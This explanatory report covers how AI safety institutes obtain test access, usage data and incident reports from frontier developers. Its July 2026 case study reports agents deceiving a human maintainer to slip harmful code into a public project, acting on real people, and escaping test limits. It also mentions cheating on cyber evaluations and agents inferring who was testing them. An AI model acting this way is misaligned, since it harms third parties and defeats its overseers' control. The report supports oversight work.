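# How AI safety institutes obtain deployment and incident data from developers and governments

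## What safety institutes are and what information they need

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced artificial intelligence and studies its risks. The United Kingdom founded the first in November 2023. By May 2024, the United States, Japan and Singapore also had institutes, and the European Union was setting up an AI Office with a similar task, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* noted at the time. These bodies mostly study general-purpose models, which are programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and other data and can answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. The companies that train the most capable models are called frontier developers.

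The company that built such a model holds most of the evidence about it. The developer can run the model months before anyone else, with its protections on or off. It keeps the logs of what users asked and what the system answered or did, and its staff are usually the first to learn that something has gone wrong. An institute sees only what the developer shows it and what it can find out from outside. When the British government founded its institute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology attributed this information gap to technical complexity, competitive pressure, legal issues and safety concerns in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The department added that most evaluations of the strongest models took place inside the companies and that no outsider could verify the results.

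Three years later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor disclosure of incidents.

### Three bodies and their legal position

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has no statutory power to make companies give it anything. Its founders wanted a research body. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. It was to obtain information through voluntary channels.

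Ministers later promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models and a statutory footing for UK AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Even the statutory footing was meant to strengthen the institute's voluntary collaboration with developers. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of ten gaps in British safeguards. It proposes a new regulator with compulsory powers, separate from UK AISI, according to the Society's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

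The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after a September 2026 presidential order directed agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov describes the order in *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

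NIST tasks CAISSI with making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations, according to its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Five large American developers had such agreements by May 2026, when the center still lacked permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) that a House committee advanced a bill in June to write the center into law.

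According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, that bill would mainly let the center continue its present work with more stability and a little more money. A statute can make an institute permanent without obliging any company to answer its questions, and in July 2026 Transformer found that nobody in the federal government or at the developers had a legal duty to listen to the center. Still, the center is easier to reorganize without a statute. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to a report relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

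Federal rules on developers are no firmer. An executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk notes in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. The American AI Security Act, a bill of 10 November 2026, would require review before release, but developers would have to give access to the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, rather than to CAISSI. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring considered the scope and timing of any federal law uncertain, with government divided after the midterm elections.

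The EU AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission, the EU's executive. It supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The Act gives the Commission binding powers, so a developer that refuses a formal request for information risks a fine.

However, an institute's legal power is a poor guide to how much it finds out. Transformer observed that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Neither institute could compel developers to cooperate, but UK AISI had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The developers wrote those documents, so the count reflects what they chose to publish as well as what each institute found, but it suggests that funding and skill can get an institute a good deal of access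 where the law provides none.

### Four kinds of information

An evaluation is a structured test of a model. The tester starts with a question, such as whether the model could help an unskilled person break into a company's network, turns it into a set of tasks, runs the model on them and scores the results. Some evaluations measure what the model can do. Others test its safeguards, the measures that keep people from using it for harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering questions and answers, and closing abusive accounts. The two need different set-ups, because a refusal is little evidence of whether the model could have done the task. Developers therefore frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, as NIST explained in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Evaluation results, such as the vulnerabilities that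 UK AISI found in GPT-5.6, show what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold under test conditions.

Deployment data describe who uses a system, for what, and with what effects. An example would be a monthly count of the accounts that asked a chatbot for help with malicious code, with the share of those requests that the filters caught. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which founded UK AISI, planned to study psychological effects, bias and other harms to society partly after release, using usage data and incident reports. It suggested that the institute might help to collate such data.

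Incident reports describe what has gone wrong. Many recent incidents involve AI agents, which NIST describes as systems that can automate complex tasks on behalf of users. Besides replying with text as a chatbot does, an agent can run programs, open websites and send messages, so its errors have direct effects. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets, according to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to the minister for AI. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. If a monitoring system had stopped the agents as they were leaving the test, and no one had been harmed, the episode would have been a near miss, and outsiders would have had no way to notice it.

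Her letter also asked the minister which reporting requirements applied to such events. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, uses "incident reporting" to mean formal notification to a designated government body, and "information sharing" to mean a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments. Britain had some information sharing but no general duty on developers to report incidents. In October the government said it was looking at how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected, in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that any reporting duty might apply only to the operators of essential services, the likely victims, and not to the AI companies.

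The remaining kind of information concerns internal use, which is how a developer uses its models inside the company, including models it never releases. The main example is using AI to build more AI. In a letter published on 30 November 2026, UK AISI warned the prime minister that laboratories already use their own systems to create the next generation of models, and that signs of AI improving itself without human involvement might appear only once the process had begun (reported by UA.News in *British PM to create AI committee*). An institute can use this information to learn what capable systems are doing before it or the public has seen them.

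### Why one kind cannot replace another

Even thorough testing before release does not remove the need for deployment and incident data, because a test can miss failures that are rare per conversation but common across a large service. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of a million. A test of 10,000 typical conversations has about a 1% chance of turning up even one case, since 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 ≈ 0.01, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases daily. Zero failures in 10,000 independent trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to roughly 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 failures a day at the same volume.

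Good evaluators find failures far more efficiently than these figures imply, because they look for the requests most likely to break the model rather than sampling at random. But the institute can learn little from a deliberately provoked failure about how often ordinary users will encounter it, and before release there is no ordinary use from which to estimate the rate. Conditions also change after release. The Japan AI Safety Institute argues that testers cannot fully determine an AI system's behaviour before deployment, because that behaviour emerges from its interaction with real users, data, tools and other systems.

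Usage data have the opposite weakness, because they show only what users have tried so far. If no skilled attacker has used the model yet, the logs will look harmless regardless of what such an attacker could do with it, and the danger will appear in them only after an attack has happened. Evaluation is meant to identify dangerous capabilities before then.

Incident reports depend on someone noticing the incident, and they are hard to interpret without figures on how much AI is being used. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no breakdown, according to *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* in IBTimes UK. The rise could mean that newer models are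 more useful to criminals, that more criminals are using the same models, or that victims have become quicker to suspect AI and report it. Each explanation calls for a different response, and usage data from developers and evaluations of the models involved would help to tell them apart.

A model that stays inside the company has no customers to generate usage data, and a test timed to a product launch comes too late or never happens. The Hugging Face breach grew out of a developer's own testing, so it was both an incident and an example of internal activity. An institute that collected only data on customers' use would have missed it.

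### The routes by which information arrives

An institute can obtain these four kinds of information in five ways, which differ mainly in what happens if the data holder refuses.

| Route | Who holds the data | What obliges them to share it | What the institute can do if they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | The developer | The agreement itself and the developer's interest in good relations; no statute | Negotiate, or wait and test the released product |
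| Legal duty | The developer | A statute, such as the EU AI Act or a US state law on frontier AI | If it is also the regulator, use its powers of enforcement; if not, ask the authority that has them |
| Another government | A foreign institute or regulator, or another agency at home | Usually no more than a memorandum or a working relationship | Ask at a higher political level, or approach the developer directly |
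| Intermediary | An evaluator, auditor, industry body or incident database | A contract, or the intermediary's own policy on publication | Rely on what the intermediary publishes, or do the work itself |
| The institute's own observation | Nobody needs to hand anything over | Nothing | Keep testing any copy it has downloaded; if a developer closes its account on an online service, turn to another route |

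Safety institutes have so far obtained most of their information through agreements, which have failed before. According to Computer Weekly, MPs were worried in 2024 by reports that the British institute could not get some models for testing before release, despite what companies had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023.

A legal duty to provide information is stronger, but the information may go to a body other than the safety institute. Under the American bill it would go to the National Security Agency, and the British committee wants it to go to a new regulator. In either case, the institute would depend on that body to pass the information on.

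Countries without frontier developers of their own find it hardest to avoid depending on other governments. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that firms based in the United States and China make most of the advanced models, beyond the reach of British law. In October 2026 ITPro reported that UK AISI had "once again" received access to major American models before release, which implies that its access had been interrupted.

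Intermediaries can add staff and expertise, but they often face the same access problems as the institutes. The Commons committee heard that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access, according to the Society for Computers & Law. Josh Gottheimer, the congressman behind the American AI Security Act, argues that outside testers also lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, MeriTalk reported.

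An institute can study an open-weight model without anyone's permission, because the developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. CAISI studied GLM-5.2 this way after the Chinese company Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026, and NIST lists the assessment among the center's publications. Downloading a model lets an institute test it but provides no data on how people use it. Even Z.ai has no logs from the copies that other people run on their own machines.

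## Voluntary agreements that give institutes access to models

Most frontier developers keep their strongest models closed. The trained parameters, called weights, stay on the company's servers, and outsiders can use the model only through an interface that the company controls. An institute that wants to test a closed model before release, or with its safeguards off, needs the developer's consent, which it gets through a voluntary agreement.

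### How an agreement works

Each developer negotiates with each institute separately. On 5 May 2026, NIST announced that its center, then called CAISI, would evaluate Microsoft's models before release for their implications for national security. The same day, UK AISI announced work with Microsoft on high-risk capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI. Governments can also renegotiate the terms. By that date, NIST had revised its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic through renegotiation to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

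The two sides must also agree on confidentiality, because a tester may see a product months before competitors do and may learn how to get round its safeguards. The most specific public wording comes from a separate American scheme, the executive order of 2 June 2026. According to NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026), the order makes early government access subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, precautions against insiders, and limits on use and disclosure. NIST's announcement of the May agreements has no such list, so outsiders cannot tell how long the center may keep a company's data or how it may use the data.

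The developer then supplies a model, which may be a snapshot (a copy saved at one point in development), a release candidate or a product already on sale. Any of these can come with or without safeguards. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, for example, covers Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5.

Little public information is available about how long tests last. The June order provides for up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier plan, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. NIST's announcement gives no minimum period for the center's own tests.

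The institute reports its results to the developer. NIST expects this to lead to "voluntary product improvements", meaning that the company decides what to fix. The exchange can also cover a company's internal systems. For example, UK AISI has attacked frontier developers' internal monitors to find weak points. The exchange can continue after a test ends, as with Anthropic's plan to do its own assessment of the transcripts from a July 2026 UK AISI test that went wrong.

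The two institutes now differ most in whether they publish their results. UK AISI has published results on named models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The American center has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). NIST did not explain in its announcement whether a developer can veto or edit a report, so we can't tell from it whether the companies had any part in the center's stopping publication.

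### What each level of access can show

Agreements to give "access" to a model can differ widely in how much they let a tester see and do. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, divides access into three levels. With black-box access, the tester sends prompts, reads the answers and receives basic documentation. Grey-box access adds some access to the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, its unedited reasoning, or the ability to train it further on chosen data. White-box access covers everything, including the weights and the training data. The report is about private evaluators, but its scale works just as well for public institutes.

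Institutes' agreements and tests suggest a more practical division, by the question that the tester wants to answer.

| What the tester gets | Question it helps to answer | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary interface, with all safeguards on | What can a user or a persistent attacker get the product to do? | Whether the model could have done a task that it refused |
| A version with reduced or no safeguards | What is the most the model can do? | How easily someone could get past the safeguards in the real product |
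| Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer | Did the model solve the task, cheat, or suspect a test? | Whether the text reflects everything that influenced the answer |
| Internal documents, such as the developer's test results and its analysis of threats | Did the developer look for the right dangers, and does its evidence support its claims? | Anything the developer did not write down or hand over |
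| Testing in a classified setting | Can the model help with tasks whose details are secret? | Whether the result is sound, since outsiders cannot check it |

Developers can grant these kinds of access in different combinations. For example, they can switch off an external filter without exposing the model's internals, so a tester can have a version without safeguards but otherwise see only prompts and answers. That is enough to measure whether an agent breaks into a simulated network, but may not be enough to explain how. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A cheated task can be scored as solved, so the tester needs a record of the agent's actions to tell the difference.

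Deeper access also helps evaluators work out why a model behaves as it does. Stephen Casper and others, cited by Hurel and colleagues, argue that evaluators limited to black-box tests can explain a model's behaviour wrongly because they lack context about its design.

Classified testing matters because the most useful test questions may be secret. A public test of whether a model will help someone build a weapon has to leave out details that would teach readers to build one, but a cleared official can use them. NIST's agreements allow classified tests, but the announcement does not mention access to reasoning traces, internal documents or weights. Outsiders also cannot assume a standard level of access. After an event in May 2026, RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reported that the field still had no shared working definition of access.

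### The American agreements from 2024 to 2026

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The American and British institutes then published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December.

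The agreements of May 2026 added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They provide for tests before release, assessments after release and other research. NIST made the center the industry's main contact in government for testing. The agreements also allow officials from across the government to take part in evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists in AI and national security that the center convenes. This lets a small center draw on experts it could not afford to employ, but the developer has to trust more people with an unreleased product.

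NIST announced at the same time that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. The total includes assessments done both before and after release, and NIST did not break it down by developer, type of test or access level, so it is a poor guide to how often a developer gave the center something it could not have obtained otherwise. For comparison, Hurel and colleagues say UK AISI evaluated 30 models in two years.

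The center dismissed a new director within days in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story in Independent en Español. In August, members of Congress began to ask why the center no longer made its safety reports public. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could alter or bury findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. The government can keep receiving information under an agreement even when the center no longer publishes its reports.

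### The unpublished federal framework

The executive order of June 2026 set up a second voluntary route alongside these agreements. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order gave officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design this route. They were to develop secret tests of models' cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer could then ask whether its model qualified, give the government early access and help choose the "trusted partners" who would receive the model before general release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the National Security Agency as the administrator of the secret tests. Taft's account does not list the safety institute among the lead bodies.

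The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but did not disclose the document, the tests' metrics or the date on which companies would start to use it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or disclose who took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chose to disclose that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and called the process "productive".

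Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, sued four federal bodies on 1 September to obtain the text, the list of participants and the legal basis. Allen (2026) set out the case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, arguing that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release products, without oversight by Congress. The order does not authorise licensing, but Mondaq's analysis suggests that companies may feel almost compelled to take part, because refusing could harm their reputation and invite national security scrutiny. A White House spokesperson defended the secrecy, telling reporters that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

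On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, although it had reached an agreement with the plaintiff in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). It did have to supply an index. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the index lists a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". It also lists 28 records, mostly emails to AI companies, that named the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest of the 28 dates from 25 June, so officials appear to have begun clearing partners about five weeks before they finished the framework.

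The government said it withheld those emails because the partners' names came from confidential customer lists that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had received. Developers have therefore given at least one government office information about who will use their models, which is a form of deployment data. The index does not show whether the safety institute also receives it.

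### What direct testing found in July 2026

UK AISI's publications show much more clearly what a voluntary agreement can yield. On 4 August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Each agent received a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and worked on it alone over many steps. The institute ran seven models 122 times in total. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with attacks.

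On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They then searched all 122 transcripts, with automated tools and by hand, for actions outside the test's scope.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
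| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and used deception to seek approval for it, but the project's human maintainer refused. Some agents also tried to influence strangers or other AI systems, and one left material that later agents found and used. The institute found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, and no agent tried to break out of the isolated environment into the institute's other systems.

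Mythos 5 acted outside the rules in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%, but these figures are not reliable estimates of how often either model misbehaves. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents built on what it left behind, so the runs were not independent. The other five models' clean records are also weak evidence. If the institute divided their 44 runs evenly, each model had about nine, and nine clean runs are compatible at 95% confidence with a true violation rate of almost 30%.

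Errors in some prompts also encouraged the behaviour by leading the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, although it misbehaved in other runs where it had the right instructions. The institute could not establish when the agents understood that their targets were real.

The institute also acknowledged that it had not specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. According to ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents Breached Security Rules* (2026), OpenAI said that both of its agent's actions used the internet in ways the test prompt forbade. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but the two ranges may have had different prompts, which would explain the discrepancy. Anthropic responded that it was working with the institute and conducting its own investigation.

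The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators wondered whether the episode was a stunt to advertise how powerful the models were. The institute's report does not read much like an advertisement. In it, the institute partly blames its own choices, and it plans to have METR, an independent evaluator, review the case.

The institute needed the developers' trust to switch off the filters, but it held the evidence because it ran the test itself and kept the transcripts. It could therefore count the failures, name the models and publish within a week. It could also review old tests, and had scanned about 40,000 earlier transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. If the developers had run the same test themselves, the institute would have learned only what they decided to report.

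### Weaknesses of access by consent

A developer can withdraw its cooperation at any time, and a government can interfere with it. In August 2026, the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* warned that the American government had shown it could order powerful models out of service. The warning concerned British infrastructure, but UK AISI depends on many of the same companies. The June order also strengthens the American government's claim to see a model "before anyone else", in the words of RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

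Developers say they want the testing. Altman told Axios that close engagement with the institutes in America, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models improved. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calling third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem", and adds that institutes have access to national security information. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the American center more money and support, the Associated Press reported. Testing gives a company expertise it cannot hire and some credibility with the public, but these incentives are weakest when the institute is most needed, for instance when a test threatens to delay a valuable product.

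Developers can also steer what outsiders examine without refusing anyone outright. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, found that companies controlled outside researchers' access and could favour work that matched their priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. A national institute has more bargaining power than a university team, but it too can test only the models developers provide.

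Even a willing developer may give an institute a different version of a model from the one the public uses. Harrington and Vermeulen found that most companies disclosed too little about model versions, and about the filters added to them, for outsiders to reproduce results. A model may improve between testing and release, and a test without filters measures an upper limit of capability that ordinary users should not be able to reach.

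It can be hard to judge whether a test configuration resembles a real one. UK AISI stressed that the configurations in its July test were not commercially available. But iTnews reported that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited partners without the safety classifiers that it builds into Fable 5, a related and more widely available model. The test may therefore have been closer to those partners' use than to the public's. Institutes can partly address this problem by testing again after release, as NIST's agreements permit.

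Time is another constraint. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's behaviour before deploying the model widely inside the company. The most worrying conduct appeared only later, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. An institute with 30 days has more time than Anthropic's own review allowed, but even then, an agent that works for days in a large network can fail in ways that a short exercise does not reproduce. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that testing before release remains necessary and that control should rest mainly on staged deployment and live monitoring.

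Computing resources limit a test in a similar way. UK AISI has shown that raising the cap on an agent's computation changes its measured capability, so a test with too little time or computation can make a model look weaker than it is. The institute has released software that continues a test only where the results are still uncertain. This saves effort on easy questions, but it does not give testers more time to observe behaviour that takes weeks to appear.

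More access also means more ways for something to go wrong, and developers cite security as a reason for restricting it. Hurel and colleagues based their report on three workshops and consultations with a total of 39 experts. They list seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- circumvention of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
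- compromised passwords or keys
- access that continues after it should have ended

Each step from black-box towards white-box access allows more rigorous testing but increases the security risk. The report proposes that evaluators get only the access they need, for a limited time, and that both sides plan for a breach. Google supported the project, which is some reason for caution because developers benefit from arguments for tighter control. However, the report argues for secure access rather than less access, and acknowledges that developers' restrictions have limited independent testing.

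The list mostly covers what people could take from a developer or do to its model. UK AISI's incident showed that the model itself could also do damage from inside the tester's systems. There had already been signs that agents could learn more about their surroundings than testers intended. In April 2026 the institute described an agent in an isolated test environment that had worked out the institute's name, the identity of a human operator and a timeline of some of its research.

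After the July incident, the institute promised live monitoring, tighter control of internet connections and checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. In October, American agencies issued voluntary guidance on securing tests of models with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. These measures make tests safer but somewhat less realistic, because a real attacker would have an open internet connection and nobody watching.

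## Data on how AI systems are used after release and inside companies

The companies that sell and use an AI model keep extensive records about it to bill customers, fix faults and catch abuse. A safety institute could use these records to learn what people do with the model and what goes wrong, but it first has to find out who holds them.

### What companies record and what institutes receive

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes between the developer that trains a model, the host that runs it on its servers and the application provider that builds a product around it. OpenAI does all three for ChatGPT. But Microsoft hosts Mistral Large, which the French company Mistral trained, so Microsoft may have logs that Mistral lacks. Deployers, the businesses that use an AI product in their work, know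 things that none of these companies can see, such as whether an agent made the payment the customer wanted.

| Record | Who usually holds it | What institutes are publicly known to receive |
|---|---|---|
| Usage volumes, by region or industry | Host | No regular supply from developers; UK AISI has used public download counts instead |
| Purposes of use | Host and application provider | Summaries that developers publish for everyone |
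| Misuse detections, refused requests and closed accounts | Host and application provider | No regular supply |
| Agents' actions | Application provider and deployer | Transcripts from an institute's own tests, but no regular supply from customers' use |
| Changes to a model | Developer | Versions supplied for testing, but no continuing log of changes |

The public record shows very little usage data reaching any institute. Developers may share some in confidence, since the American center's 2026 agreements with them support information-sharing, according to CDO Magazine. But there is no public evidence that any developer regularly sends UK AISI or the American center usage statistics, counts of banned accounts or customers' agent logs.

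The institutes can read what companies publish. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity have released studies of how people use their products, and *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) compares their results. Computing and mathematical work made up about 37% of ChatGPT use, 36% of use of Anthropic's Claude website and 52% of use of Claude through its programming interface, but only 6.5% of use of Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

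That gap is partly real and partly a result of how the companies count. Microsoft's method spreads a general activity, such as writing, across many occupations, which makes the shares of different occupations look more even. The studies also cover different months. An institute that relies on published summaries can't rerun the analyses with the same categories and period to make the results comparable.

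### A proposal to connect usage with harm

In a 2024 proposal, Stein and his co-authors argued that governments should take the lead in monitoring AI after release, because companies have little incentive to share what they know and outside researchers have little access. They wanted governments to collect information on how businesses build models into their products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. Stein was at the University of Oxford at the time and later also worked at UK AISI.

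A government might ask hosts for the number of users, the total number of requests, a breakdown by industry and region, and the minutes of downtime per month. Application providers could report what people use the product for and how often the model uses tools such as a web browser. They could also supply anonymised conversations from users who had agreed to share them. Stein and colleagues also suggest collecting misuse statistics, such as how many requests a model declined and how many accounts a company closed.

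Governments could start by extending the voluntary testing agreements to cover usage data. The proposal models this on Britain's Office for National Statistics, which already receives aggregated data from payment companies. A stronger version would resemble the Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets that office compel businesses to answer its surveys. Under the proposal, governments would start with a few requests, check whether the answers are useful, and revise the questions.

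The proposal depends on linking these records to one another. Suppose regulators receive 50 complaints of discrimination about each of two models that employers use to screen job applications. The complaints alone make the models look equally bad. If usage data show that one model screened 10,000 applications and the other a million, the first has a complaint rate 100 times higher. Investigators can then check whether the difference remains when they compare similar jobs, and whether it began with a particular version of the model. If it did, the developer has a specific change to examine. (The numbers are invented, but the use of AI to screen CVs is one of the paper's own examples.)

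Investigators need every company to label its records in compatible ways, with the model version, date and type of use. They also need information about people who never use the system but are affected by it, such as rejected applicants. Usage logs don't record what happened to an applicant afterwards, so Stein and colleagues would combine them with surveys and economic statistics.

A company's misuse statistics depend on how much misuse it detects as well as how much occurs. If its count of banned accounts rises from 400 to 800, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have become twice as good at catching it. An institute would therefore need to know how the company finds misuse and when its method changed, as well as the count. Stein and colleagues warn that requiring companies to report such figures could encourage them to detect less misuse. They also acknowledge that detailed figures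 could help attackers and reveal gaps in the market to competitors.

Since 2024, governments have taken up parts of this programme. UK AISI has studied the tools that agents use, and the American center has researched monitoring and ways to analyse confidential data. In March 2026, NIST (2026) announced a partnership between the center and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government. Their work includes tools to help agencies measure how AI systems perform after deployment. A government can study how its own staff use AI without a developer's consent, but the findings may not apply to the public. There is still no public sign that any government routinely links developers' usage data to records of harm.

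### Why the data are hard to collect

The American center asked practitioners what makes deployed AI systems hard to monitor. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The workshops drew about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The report sorts the comments and excerpts into six kinds of monitoring: whether a system still works as intended, whether the service is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what its large-scale effects are. It catalogues problems that people raised, so it is better evidence that a problem exists than of how common it is.

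Companies often lack the data that an institute would ask them for. A developer may not know how people use its model unless the deployer monitors that use and reports back. When a system runs across many machines, its logs may be scattered among them. Some participants said that many organisations do not check whether customers who adapt a model then use it in ways that break the terms of service. Employers may also not know which AI services their staff use through personal accounts.

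Even when a company has logs of an agent's activity, it may not be free to share them. The logs can contain personal data that the company cannot legally pass on without consent, and the company may have promised its business customers privacy. Removing names does not always help, because someone could still identify the user from, for instance, the timing and details of the agent's actions.

Participants also complained that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. A legal duty to report could overcome this reluctance and make companies keep better logs in future, but it could not recover data that was never logged. Rao and colleagues also found no agreed standards for what to measure, so even companies willing to share data might send an institute figures it could not compare.

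### Learning from logs without reading them

An institute rarely needs to read individual conversations. If it wants to know whether more people are asking for help with malicious code, a monthly total is usually enough. The developer can produce such totals by grouping conversations. Anthropic does this with Clio, a system in which a language model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and analysts look at each group's description and size.

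Grouping protects privacy best when the groups are large and their descriptions vague, but such groups are the least useful for finding a rare danger. If the system hides groups below a minimum size, the results could omit five people working on a biological weapon. Rao and colleagues note that Clio also cannot show for certain why someone made a request. A question about how a virus spreads may come from a student or an attacker.

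Grouping also lets the developer choose the question. The institute can instead write its own question as a small program and send it to the developer. For example, the program might count the accounts that the developer's filters flagged for malicious code in each week of October. The developer checks that the program does nothing else, runs it on its own machines and sends back only the counts. The institute never holds the logs, and it can ask several companies the same question.

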